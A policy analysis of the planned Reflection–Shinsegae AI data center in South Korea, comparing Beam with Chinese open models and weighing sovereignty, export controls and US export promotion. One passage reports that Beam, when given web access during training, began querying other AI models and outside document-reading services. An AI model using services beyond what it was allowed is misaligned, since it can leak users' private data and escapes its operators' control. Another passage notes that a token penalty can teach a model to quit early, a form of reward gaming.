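Beam roughly ties with GLM-5.2 and trails the other two. On Terminal-Bench it fails about twice as often as DeepSeek's model.

Reflection told reporters that Beam was comparable to GLM-5.2, which *Nvidia-Backed Reflection Unveils Open AI Model, Taking on China* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) described as a Chinese flagship. But Z.ai had announced a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on an independent index, seven points above GLM-5.2 and level with Kimi K3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Reflection may have had a good reason to compare Beam with the older model, because Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for a time over fears that hackers would misuse the model. Still, a Korean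 customer choosing a model in November could download GLM-5.3.

### Independent tests

Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so outside tests are better evidence. The Intelligence Index, from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version. Tests whose questions or answers are private make up 60 percent of the score, so developers cannot train their models on them.

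Beam was not among the models discussed in that announcement. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, put Beam's score on the new index at about 17.7. GLM-5.3 scored 32, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, scored 46.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests are closer to the work the Korean center's customers would want done. They give AI agents long assignments from particular professions, including healthcare and finance, two of the three markets that Korean reporters expected the center to serve.

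| Model | Intelligence Index | Healthcare tasks | Finance tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | About 17.7 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 4.4% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | Not available | 4% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Not available | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (American, closed) | 58 | 48.3% | 42.5% |

Beam has the lowest score in every column. The gap in healthcare means little in practice, because one model fails 95 percent of its assignments and the other 99 percent, and no hospital could rely on either. The gap is larger in finance, where GLM-5.3 succeeds about seven times as often as Beam.

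Beam's size accounts for part of this. Beam uses 23 billion parameters for each token. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) vs. Kimi K3 (Max)* lists 40 billion for GLM-5.3 and 104 billion for Kimi K3. Antonoglou, Reflection's technology chief, told Marshall that Beam belongs with the mid-sized "workhorse" models that companies use for everyday tasks. But he put the Flash models from China's DeepSeek in the same class, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored Beam, with 32 on the index and 12.5 percent on the finance tasks.

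The two Chinese models also have different strengths. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GLM-5.3 completed 42 percent of a newer set of command-line tasks, compared with 13 percent for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored higher on difficult academic questions (27 percent to 18) and research-level physics (40.5 percent to 33.5). A Korean manufacturer might therefore prefer GLM-5.3, and a university might prefer Kimi K3.

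#### America's other models

Beam is one of many American models, and American companies lead overall. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the index in October, and the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader. The gap was three points on the previous version of the index. Artificial Analysis changed several tests at once, so the wider gap could mean that open-weight models had done unusually well on public questions, or that they do worse on harder tasks.

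The best American models, however, are closed. A Korean bank can use them only on terms set by their developers, the dependence that the Shinsegae project was supposed to reduce. Among models that a Korean company can download, the United States is further behind China, although Reflection does not make the best American one. FutureSearch gave Inkling 2 Small, an open-weight model from the American startup Thinking Machines, a score of about 30.6, close to GLM-5.3 and well ahead of Beam.

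The joint venture could offer Inkling, or any other model whose license allows it, on the same Nvidia chips. The center's American hardware could therefore succeed even if Reflection's models did not. But Reflection would then contribute mainly engineering and access to chips, which Shinsegae could get from other companies.

#### How much the scores matter for a center that does not exist

The Korean center is unlikely to open before the end of the decade, so Reflection's rate of improvement matters more than model scores from 2026. Beam's scores were still rising when its training run ended, Pogorelec reported, so more training would probably have improved it. Reflection has also committed to spending about $1.8 billion a year on computing power from SpaceX.

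FutureSearch still gave Reflection only an 8 percent chance of having the top open-weight model on the index at any time before 2028, because Chinese developers release better models every few months and several American companies are competing for the same position. It also considered that Nvidia might absorb Reflection first. But Reflection does not need the top model to be useful in South Korea. A model slightly worse than the best Chinese one might be enough if it worked well in Korean and came with local engineers.

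### What it costs to finish a task

Reflection's main argument for Beam is efficiency. The company says that on reasoning tests Beam matches GLM-5.2 with a third to a quarter of the computing power. It estimated this with a common rule of thumb:

computing per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated.

The 2 is there because each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. By this formula, Beam needs about 46 billion operations per token, GLM-5.3 needs 80 billion and Kimi K3 needs 208 billion. If GLM-5.2 has about as many active parameters as its successor, Beam's smaller size makes each token

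80 ÷ 46 ≈ 1.7 times cheaper to compute.

To reach a total saving of three to four times, Beam must also produce answers about half as long as GLM-5.2's.

Antonoglou said Reflection had achieved this by penalizing Beam for unnecessary tokens during training. If a developer does this carelessly, the model learns to give up, because stopping early uses the fewest tokens. Reflection avoided this with a very large amount of reinforcement learning, enough for Beam to learn both to solve tasks and to be brief.

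This has some independent support. After early testing, Artificial Analysis expected Beam to be among the most token-efficient open models for its level of intelligence, according to a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026). That judgment compares Beam with models of similar ability, not with the best Chinese ones. Marshall also noticed that Reflection left DeepSeek out of its chart of scores and token use, although DeepSeek is known for efficiency.

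The formula leaves out the work of reading the customer's prompt, some of the cost of handling long texts and the overhead of running a service. It also ignores failed attempts. Suppose that Beam used a quarter as much computing power as GLM-5.3 on each of Surge AI's finance tasks. At their measured success rates, GLM-5.3 would need

1 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 9 attempts for each success,

and Beam would need

1 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 67 attempts, which use as much computing as 67 ÷ 4 ≈ 17 of GLM-5.3's.

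Beam would cost almost twice as much per finished task, despite being four times cheaper per attempt. On easier work, such as sorting customer complaints, both models would nearly always succeed, so Beam would remain cheaper. Whether Beam saves E-mart money therefore depends on how hard E-mart's tasks are.

Chinese models are not always cheap either. GLM-5.3's developer charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, and Moonshot charges $3 and $15 for Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis spent an average of $5.01 on each task it gave GLM-5.3 in the new index. The roughly 119,000 output tokens per task cost only about 52 cents, so most of the money must have gone on input tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 per task and scored 55, compared with GLM-5.3's 32, so a Korean company willing to use a closed model could get better answers for about a quarter of the money.

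Beam had no list price when its weights came out. Reflection's own service was free during a public test, and other hosting companies could set their own prices. The joint venture would set prices at the Korean center and would have to recover the cost of the chips whichever model its customers used.

### Korean, security and support

The Intelligence Index is almost entirely in English, and Artificial Analysis measures other languages separately. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can draft a Korean contract or choose the right level of politeness for a customer. A model with few Korean word parts in its vocabulary also costs more to use in Korean, because it splits a Korean sentence into more tokens than an English one and customers pay for the extra tokens.

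Reflection has promised models tuned to Korean language and culture, but there are no known results for Beam in Korean. Beam will have local competition, including *Solar Open 2*, an open model that a Korean company built for Korean, English and Japanese. Reflection's permissive license might help Beam compete, because a Korean company could retrain the model on its own text and sell the result.

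Security is often the main objection to Chinese AI, but people tend to confuse two risks. One is that a customer's data will reach China. This is a real concern with a Chinese app or a service running on Chinese servers, but it mostly disappears when the customer runs downloaded weights on its own machines without internet access. The other risk is that the model itself will produce bad output, such as insecure code in certain situations or slanted answers about Chinese politics. Nobody can rule this out by inspecting the model's billions of weights, so a careful customer has to test the model.

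American models need testing too. Pogorelec reported that when Beam had web access during training, it began querying other language models and using online services that read text from scanned documents. A bank's agent that did the same with a loan application could send a customer's private information to an outside company. The operator would have to restrict and record the agent's internet access, just as it would with a Chinese model.

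Reflection's clearest advantage may be support. Korean companies that download Chinese weights have to run them themselves or hire someone who will. Reflection plans to put its own engineers on the project, and a ministry could hold the joint venture to a contract if the system failed. But according to FutureSearch, Reflection had only about 230 employees in July, and the company is also trying to build new models. Korean cloud companies could offer similar support for Chinese models if their customers wanted it.

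### Which models Korean companies use

Chinese models have spread widely because they are good and anyone can download them. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that Moonshot can reach customers far beyond its own data centers by giving away Kimi K3's weights, since other companies can then run the model. Marshall reports that many American companies have already adopted Chinese open models to save money, so a data center's American origin is unlikely to stop Korean companies from doing the same.

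Download figures support this. In the year to August 2025, Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for just under 16 percent, according to researchers at MIT and Hugging Face. Downloads are a rough measure, because a student who tries a model once counts the same as a bank that uses it every day. The figures are also more than a year old.

There is no known figure for the share of Korean companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The limited evidence suggests that Korean institutions distrust Chinese services but Korean engineers are willing to use Chinese weights. In February 2025, several ministries blocked DeepSeek's chatbot on their computers, and the privacy regulator had new downloads suspended for about two months. Yet Naver used a component of Alibaba's Qwen to process images in one of its own models, and in January 2026 this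 counted against the company in the government's contest to develop a national model.

Chinese models compete for customers in South Korea, and an American product could in principle win some of them, but Beam is not yet good enough to do so on quality. The center would not keep Chinese models out either. Qwen and GLM run on Nvidia chips, and a customer that rented computing power from Shinsegae could load either unless the contract forbade it. The export program bans consortia from including Chinese models in the packages they sell, but its published rules do not restrict what foreign customers run on equipment they have bought.

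By restricting exports of its top models, China could help Reflection more than the US government could. FutureSearch mentions a Chinese draft that would put export controls on the weights of those models. If China stopped publishing its best weights, Korean companies could keep the versions they already had but would need another supplier for better ones. Reflection would then compete mainly with Korean developers and other American ones.

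### Which chips South Korea buys

Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, was trying to sell them in South Korea. In November 2025, its Korean subsidiary announced that it would launch the Ascend 950 chip there in 2026 as an alternative to Nvidia's chips. A Korean company could conceivably have chosen Huawei equipment, since the mobile carrier LG Uplus had built part of its network with it.

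Huawei would probably have trouble supplying a 250-megawatt data center. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably deliver nearly all of them within China. Its output has probably grown since, but a center of this size would need about 110,000 Nvidia chips, or an even larger number of Huawei's weaker ones.

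Electricity would also have been a problem. In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's largest system at the time used about 2.3 times as much power per calculation as Nvidia's equivalent. At that ratio, a 250-megawatt center full of Huawei chips would do as much work as an Nvidia center of

250 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 109 megawatts.

China can make up for inefficient chips by building more power stations. Shinsegae had yet to secure a grid connection, and with those chips it would have had to pay for more than twice the electricity to get the same result. Both chipmakers have released better chips since then, so the ratio may now be different.

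The legal risk alone might have ruled Huawei out. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips could be violating American export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. Shinsegae has investments in the United States and a chairman who cultivates ties with its government, and using the chips would have put both at risk. Few Korean programmers knew how to use them either, since most AI software runs on Nvidia's programming tools.

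Korean companies were meanwhile placing large orders with Nvidia, including 260,000 GPUs planned in 2025. *Dream factory* (Park, 2026) reports that SK Telecom agreed with Nvidia in June 2026 to cooperate on everything from chips to data center operations. SK Telecom plans to build a gigawatt-scale AI cloud by 2027, four times the size of Shinsegae's center. South Korea's memory makers also have a stake in Nvidia's success.

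The deal almost certainly did not take a chip order away from China. Without Reflection, Shinsegae might have built a data center with another American partner, such as OpenAI, or built a smaller one, or none. If it had built none, the center's intended customers would probably have rented Nvidia chips from Naver or SK Telecom. Chips are in short supply, so Nvidia could have sold Shinsegae's share to someone else. Buyers would have chosen American hardware in each case, so the deal is open to the criticism that Washington is promoting sales that would happen anyway.

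### What other countries choose

A Korean center could still matter to the contest with China if it persuaded other governments to choose American technology. There is no sign of this so far, which is unsurprising because the companies have no building or customers to show.

Chinese hardware is a more realistic choice in some of these countries than in South Korea. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. The government withdrew the statement within days, after it attracted attention in Washington. Whatever the plan's status, Malaysian officials had at least considered Huawei, and there is no comparable evidence that Shinsegae did. American rules may also push buyers towards China, since the new license requirement for advanced chips covers Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand but not South Korea. An Indonesian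 company that wanted to build a similar project might face months of delay.

Other countries can compare the models themselves without waiting for a demonstration. A programmer in Jakarta can download Beam, GLM-5.3 and Inkling today and test them in Indonesian on the same rented computer. The result will depend on how good the models are and what they cost to run, and the Korean data center won't affect either until Reflection can use it to train a better model.

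## How analysts and Koreans judge the deal

Critics doubt that a data center with American chips, models and engineers can give South Korea AI it controls. They also doubt that the US government did much to bring the project about. The companies and the administration have reasonable replies to both criticisms, and events since March have tested some of those replies.

### What Koreans could control at the center

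Laskin promised that South Korea could "control, audit and evolve" the infrastructure on its own terms. Open weights help most with auditing. With a copy of Beam, Korean officials could try to provoke dangerous answers and record the model's internal activity as it runs. Reflection's post-training recipes show how the company shaped the model's behavior, but not all the data used earlier in training. The promise also covered Nvidia's chips, which are part of the infrastructure. Nvidia keeps some of the software inside them secret, so Korean engineers could measure what the chips do but not read all the code that runs them.

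To "evolve" a model, a Korean team would need permission, computing power and skill. Beam's license gives permission, and the finished center would have about ten times as many chips as Reflection used for Beam's reinforcement learning. Korean companies also have the skill. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang et al., 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all trained large language models before ChatGPT came out. A Korean operator could therefore replace Reflection's engineers, at some cost, much more easily than it could replace Nvidia's GPUs.

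"Control" is the weakest part of the promise. Laskin spoke of the Republic of Korea, but a joint venture of Reflection and Shinsegae would own the center, and press reports disagree about who would run it. A ministry that rented computing power there would be a customer. It could take its copy of the model to another data center, which is real protection if the owners treat it badly. But it would have no say in who else used the center or when the owners bought new chips.

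The think tank CNAS (2026) makes the best case for accepting these limits. It argues that open models ease other countries' worries about sovereignty because those countries can adapt and audit American technology without ongoing access to American servers. Few countries can build every layer of AI technology themselves, so a model that keeps working after its developer withdraws support is worth having, even if it runs on imported chips.

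Laskin has also described open models in a less reassuring way. According to Digital Today, he called them a "Trojan horse" that brings in chips, software and applications, and said he wanted to keep other countries from depending on Chinese infrastructure. His wording may have changed in translation between English and Korean, but the business logic is fairly clear. Reflection gives the model away, and its users then need American chips. A Korean customer therefore depends less on the model's developer but still depends as much on the chipmaker.

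### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 Koreans learned how risky it can be to depend on a foreign AI model. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who three months earlier had promised to support the Shinsegae project, sent the American AI company Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

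The models stayed off for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The administration lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. South Korea was not exempted, despite being an ally. *"AI 영토 뺏기면 기술 식민지"…'소버린 AI'에 사활 거는 이유* (심, 2026) describes the order as the first time Washington had extended its technology controls from chips and equipment to AI models.

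Anthropic keeps the weights of both models private, so the affair does not show that Washington could switch off a model like Beam. If anything, it is the best evidence for Laskin's side, because a Korean bank running Beam on its own servers would have noticed nothing on 12 June. American export rules also generally do not restrict software that its owner has published for anyone to download.

That protection covers only what Koreans have already downloaded. If Lutnick had sent Reflection a similar letter in early October, before it published Beam's weights, Koreans would have had nothing to download. A version that Reflection tuned for one Korean ministry and kept private might not count as published. Washington has little reason to restrict Beam, which is far weaker than Fable 5. If Reflection someday trains a model as good as the best closed ones, officials will have more reason to hold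 it back, and Koreans would want that model most. This is a guess about future policy, but Kan and colleagues report similar delays to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 and Astra.

They also warn that open weights do not eliminate dependence. Some developers now attach conditions to their licenses, as Moonshot does for large companies that want to sell access to Kimi K3. A developer may also stop publishing its weights, which would leave customers that must keep their data on their own premises with an aging model. In their view, only a country that trains its own model on its own GPUs avoids these problems completely. Even that country would probably buy the GPUs from Nvidia, which they call sovereign AI's largest supporter.

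Cody notes that Washington gave up its restriction within three weeks, and thinks it was hard to sustain while other suppliers offer comparable models. This is a fair argument against expecting a long cutoff, but it is less reassuring for a hospital that cannot wait 18 days. A restriction on chips would also be easier to sustain, because Nvidia has fewer rivals.

### The remote-access rule

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips is more directly relevant to the center. Ordinary chip shipments to South Korea probably still need no license, but the rule's ownership checks and its limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies would apply there.

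An operator that wants a steady supply of Nvidia chips has to accept some American conditions about whom it serves. The Korean parliament did not vote on those conditions and cannot repeal them, so South Korea would not have full control over the center.

The American rule is especially relevant to Shinsegae because its online marketplace, Gmarket, belongs to a joint venture with Alibaba, the Chinese developer of the Qwen models. South Korea's competition authority approved the venture in September 2025 on condition that Gmarket and Alibaba's shopping site AliExpress keep their Korean customers' data separate. If Gmarket wanted to rent chips at the new center, the operator would first have to determine how the rule treats a company with a large Chinese shareholder.

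A defender of the deal can reply that the rule comes with Nvidia's chips, whoever the partner is. Naver's data center in Sejong has to meet the same conditions, and few Korean hospitals or ministries have Chinese owners. This reply is correct, and it supports a point made by Ahn Kwang-seob, an adjunct professor at Sejong University. He argued in a June column for ZDNet Korea that people who want sovereign AI should look at the supply chain before the model.

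A Korean hospital's exposure would depend on whether it chose a closed American model, Reflection's model at the Shinsegae center, or a Korean company's model on the same chips.

| Event | Closed American model | Reflection's model at the center | Korean model at the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington orders the developer to cut off foreigners | The service stops | The downloaded copy keeps running, but new versions may not arrive | No direct effect |
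| The American developer stops publishing weights | No effect | The hospital keeps an aging model, which Koreans can retrain | No effect |
| Washington stops chip exports to South Korea | Little immediate effect | The installed chips keep running, without replacements | The installed chips keep running, without replacements |
| Reflection leaves the project | No effect | The operator needs other engineers for the model and the equipment | The operator needs other engineers for the equipment |

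Reflection's model would be much better than a rented one in the first event, the only one of the four that has happened to an American AI company's Korean customers. A Korean model would do better still, though not against a chip embargo, which is probably the least likely event because American companies need South Korea's memory chips.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

In June 2025, nine months before Reflection and Shinsegae signed, the Korean government announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project, which is supposed to produce models that Korean organizations can train, change and run without any foreign AI company. Kan and colleagues describe the project as a tournament. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the game company NC's AI business, and the startup Upstage. The government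 planned to judge their models roughly every six months, eliminate the weakest team and give that team's resources to the others.

The government helped the teams with chips, data and staff. For the first round it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly on books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could share. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from overseas, but only Upstage accepted.

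Benchmark scores counted for 40 percent of the first result, expert reviews for 35 percent and user tests for 25 percent. NC came last. The government also disqualified Naver, because its model processed images and sound with components from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver answered that it had its own versions and could swap them in at any time. But the government decided that a team could copy a foreign design as long as it trained every part from scratch, including auxiliary parts. A supplementary contest added Motif Technologies, a Korean startup, as a fourth team. All four published new models in July 2026, and the government announced the results on 18 August.

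A Reflection model would not count as Korean by this standard. If Shinsegae's joint venture retrained Beam on Korean text, it would still be building on weights trained by an American company, and the government rejected Naver's entry for a much smaller breach. The contest rules do not apply to a private data center, but they show how the Korean government defines an independent model when it pays for one. The companies' March announcement used "fully sovereign" in a looser sense.

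The data center could nevertheless help the national project, which is short of computing power. The center might eventually hold more than 35 times as many chips as the government rented for the first round, and most of them would be faster. The project's entire budget is about $350 million, roughly a twentieth of the center's reported cost. LG or Upstage could rent chips there to train a larger model, and a ministry could run the winning model there.

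The deal could also hurt Korea's national AI model project. Reflection planned to build Korean-language models, which would compete with the national models for the same ministries and banks. SK Telecom, which the government is supporting, builds data centers as well as models, so it would lose revenue if a customer moved to Shinsegae. Seoul also wants to run the national models partly on Korean-designed AI chips, according to 심, whereas Reflection's plan depends on Nvidia's.

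The government had planned to pick two winners at the end of 2026, but by June the date had moved to 2027. The Shinsegae center will not open before the winners are known, so for now it neither helps the contestants nor competes with them. If it does open, its effect will depend on whether it offers Korean models alongside Reflection's. The companies have not announced a decision on this.

### What Koreans have said

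No senior Korean official appears to have said publicly whether the Shinsegae deal supports or undercuts the national project. The companies announced in March that Seoul backed their agreement. In June, after Washington blocked the Anthropic models, Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, said a country without its own AI will end up depending on someone else, 심 reports. Bae was defending Korean models in general. But he had also signed the October 2025 technology agreement with Kratsios, so he evidently does not think independence rules out American help.

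Business newspapers welcomed the data center. Financial News' *An AI-Centric Business Overhaul, a Fresh Challenge for Shinsegae* (2026), an editorial from the day after the announcement, treated it as a retailer's answer to stagnant sales. It called on the Korean government to ease the rules on power supply, sites and the environment, and to offer larger tax incentives. These requests indicated what the project lacked, and Washington could grant none of them. The editorial did not discuss dependence on American suppliers.

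Korean commentary became more worried after the Fable 5 shutdown. In *폭탄이 된 '빌려 쓰는 AI'…'소버린 AI'가 답이다*, a July column in the Electronic Times, 최 (2026) wrote that people had spent two years asking which model was the most powerful, but that the question was now who could cut off access. Its headline calls rented AI a bomb and sovereign AI the answer. Korean readers could take this as an argument for Reflection's downloadable weights or for a purely Korean model, and the shutdown supports either reading.

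Other Koreans question the expense of a national model. In a September column for ZDNet Korea, Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, wrote that critics ask why the country should build its own model when people can use an American or Chinese one. According to Lee, ChatGPT had 23.45 million monthly users in South Korea in April, about 45 percent of the population. American models perform better, and Chinese open-weight models are cheap. Lee wants to continue the project, but Reflection faces the same problem, because it also has to persuade Koreans to give up better or cheaper models for the sake of control.

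A July article on sovereign AI in the weekly magazine Hankyoreh 21 raised a different objection, warning that patriotism and talk of international competition can hide threats to democracy and people's data rights. The article was about sovereign AI in general, but its warning fits the Shinsegae project. The Financial News editorial noted approvingly that Shinsegae wants to combine its huge store of shopping data with location information and AI. Keeping all of this on Korean servers would give the country more control over the data, but might not give shoppers any more control.

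Heesoo Jang, a journalism scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, finds in *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency* that governments and companies use the language of autonomy while remaining inside an infrastructure that the United States dominates. Chavez (2026) took a similar view of American policy a month before the signing, arguing in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that Washington was offering sovereignty on its own terms while many countries were trying to depend on it less. Jang drew on news coverage, which is good evidence of how people use the language of autonomy. Judging how much control a particular Korean customer would have requires the contracts, which Reflection and Shinsegae have not written yet.

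### Whether the deal needed Washington

Much of the criticism of the American AI Exports Program concerns additionality, which is whether public support causes something that would not otherwise have happened. Winter-Levy and Tawil argued in June that the program leaves the main strategic decisions to whichever companies apply, and so risks approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. CNAS had recommended in 2025 that public money go to strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver.

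*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes the political side of the risk. American AI companies already sell abroad without much difficulty, so they might take government help they do not need, and the government might claim their deals as political wins. The paper raises this as a possibility for the program as a whole, and the Korean deal looks like an early example.

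A deal in South Korea is also unlikely to need government help. According to Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, American companies do well through ordinary commercial channels where markets are robust, but tend to fall behind Chinese companies where capital is scarce and governments are weaker. South Korea is rich, and its companies had ordered large numbers of Nvidia chips before Reflection and Shinsegae began talking.

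The companies' needs can be set against what Washington is known to have provided by early December.

| What the project needed | Who could provide it | Washington's known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A partner | The companies themselves | None; Laskin approached Chung |
| Nvidia chips | Nvidia, through Reflection | None; shipments probably need no license |
| Land, permits and a grid connection | Korean authorities and the electric utility | None |
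| 10 trillion won or more | Banks and investors, possibly with a US federal loan | No loan announced |
| Korean customers | Companies and ministries | Public praise and a ceremony |

The timing supports the same conclusion. BizHanKook reports that Chung and Laskin were discussing cooperation in December 2025, when the export program existed but was not yet open to applications. Asia Business Daily's *Strategic Partnership with U.S. Reflection AI* reports that Lutnick called the partnership a "historic milestone" at the signing, but the companies had already chosen each other by then.

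Washington may still have made a difference. Trump had announced the export program five months before Chung and Laskin met, and the hope of official backing may have encouraged both of them. Shinsegae's decision was unusual for a retailer. Its rival Lotte has concentrated on spreading AI through its existing businesses (구, 2026, *신동빈 'AX'·정용진 '동맹'…같은 듯 다른 AI 승부수*), and one Lotte company uses an AI agent to cut a search for foreign buyers from more than 50 hours to about three. Chung may have gone much further because of his connections in Washington, the flat sales at E-mart, or Laskin's pitch, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

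#### The administration's case

The administration's supporters base their case on competition with China. David Fogel, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Global Markets, told a congressional hearing in July that this was "a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). He said the export program's 78 applications were about three times as many as officials had expected. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that American standards spread along with American technology. On this view, a deal can be worth promoting even if it would have gone ahead anyway, because other governments see it and follow its example.

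Officials can also offer practical help, such as the advocacy that designation may bring. An ambassador can get a startup with about 230 employees a meeting with a Korean minister who might otherwise refuse. Reflection was little known in South Korea, so such an introduction could help it more than a faster license review.

Leicht gives a better answer to the additionality criticism in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*. He agrees with the critics that promoted exports have to go where the market currently does not. Private companies follow profits, he argues, which gives a country unstable access. Public services, such as AI for schools or national security, need local support that a seller may not find worth providing unless a government pushes for it. Reflection and Shinsegae want Korean agencies as customers. If American officials helped them build a dependable service for those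 agencies, the help would be additional in Leicht's sense, even though the chips would have reached South Korea anyway.

The government's export controls weaken the case. The Fable 5 order came while companies were preparing to apply to the program, and industry sources told Axios that a restriction on one company or layer can harm the others (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said he hoped Washington would promote American companies evenly. Lutnick and Helberg had singled out Reflection for praise in March, before any company could apply. Axios also reported that joining the program still had benefits and that other AI companies might avoid Anthropic's troubles.

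#### Too few people

Concerns also came up at the July hearing about whether the State and Commerce departments had enough staff, and clear enough responsibilities, for their growing work in commercial diplomacy. The Foreign Commercial Service, which carries out the export program abroad, has about 200 personnel and works at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. Fogel replied that its offices cover about 95 percent of the world economy. The service has about six people for each of the 33 designated consortia, and they must also help every other American exporter.

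Additionality also matters because staff time is limited. An officer who spends a week on a Korean deal that would happen anyway cannot spend that week in a country where Huawei is about to win a contract. Fogel's 95 percent is a good answer for South Korea, one of the world's larger economies, but not for the smaller countries where companies most need help.

The official totals do not show how well the staff use their time. IANS reports that Commerce counted $428 billion in client-verified deals in 2025, and that the State Department claimed to have contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains since January 2025. A client can confirm that it signed a contract and that officials helped, but it is much harder for the client to know whether it would have signed anyway, and it has little reason to tell the officials if so.

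#### What Winter-Levy and Tawil would change

Winter-Levy and Tawil want officials to ask whether a deal has a serious customer, whether the customer's country could lean towards either Washington or Beijing, and whether the use would be costly to move to another supplier. They would also check the seller's track record and look for signs that the buyer intends to buy. The Korean deal would have done badly on most of these criteria in March 2026. Shinsegae is a serious company but had signed only a statement of intent, Reflection had not yet published a model, and South Korea was already buying American chips.

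The condition about switching costs is relevant to both disputes. A use that is hard to move to another vendor is valuable to Washington because it leads to further American sales. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion piece in favor of the program, says that a country's choice of vendor is also a choice about governance, and "nearly impossible to reverse" once the infrastructure is in place. A Korean critic could use the same point to argue against the Shinsegae project. Open weights make it easier to change vendors, so the American advantage will be less lasting the more fully Reflection keeps its promise to South Korea.

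Winter-Levy and Tawil would have Washington start deals itself only in the rare cases where only a government can remove an obstacle. The foreign buyer would explain what it needs, and Commerce and the Trade and Development Agency would turn that into a document specific enough for American companies to bid on. The buyer would choose among the bids, and federal lenders could then support the winner. If Shinsegae had used this process, OpenAI and others could have bid openly against Reflection, and the result would have been better evidence of what Korean buyers want.

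They expect government involvement to help most where rules on keeping data inside a country, or worries about intellectual property, hold up a promising deal. South Korea has such obstacles, including a security certification for public-sector cloud services that American companies have long complained about. If American diplomats obtained a clear route to certification for the Shinsegae center, they would give the two companies something they could not buy themselves.

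*America's AI Exports Program*, a paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also makes proposals that would help with sovereignty. It recommends putting data centers inside the customer's country and using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it, so that the operator cannot read it. The Shinsegae plan already puts the data center in Korea, and a Korean ministry that did not fully trust the joint venture might ask for confidential computing. The paper also recommends giving partner countries the means to evaluate American models themselves and setting benchmarks for the program's success.

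Winter-Levy and Tawil admit that their own test has an awkward consequence, because the deals that need government support are also the ones most likely to become white elephants, expensive projects that nobody uses. This applies to Shinsegae more closely now than it did in March, when the companies seemed ready to go ahead without official support. By December they had no site and no announced lender. If a federal loan rescued the project, Washington could fairly say that the data center would not exist without it, but taxpayers would have reason to ask why private lenders had stayed away.

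### Partnership without taking sides

Reema Bhattacharya, head of Asia research at the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft, was one of the few outside analysts to comment on the deal in the week it was signed. She told AFP, in a report published by The Star, that Washington sees such deals as strengthening partner countries and reducing reliance on China. But most Asian governments do not want to choose between the United States and China. She expected them to balance American partnerships "on their terms" with concessions to China that keep relations stable.

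The Korean evidence for her regional forecast is mixed. South Korea signed the Pax Silica declaration and several of its ministries blocked DeepSeek's chatbot, which looks more like taking a side. Korean companies fit her description better. Naver used parts of Qwen and then took money from Nvidia, and Shinsegae partners with Alibaba in online shopping and with Reflection in AI.

Bhattacharya also said that most Asian countries could not realistically become fully self-sufficient in AI in the near term, and were trying to become less vulnerable instead. She is surely right about chips, but South Korea may be an exception for models, since several of its companies have trained their own from scratch. Reduced vulnerability is a more useful standard for judging the data center than Laskin's promise or his critics' idea of full independence, because it allows for degrees. A ministry that now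 rents a closed American model would be less vulnerable with Beam on a Korean server, while one that could run LG's model in Naver's data center would gain very little by switching to Beam.
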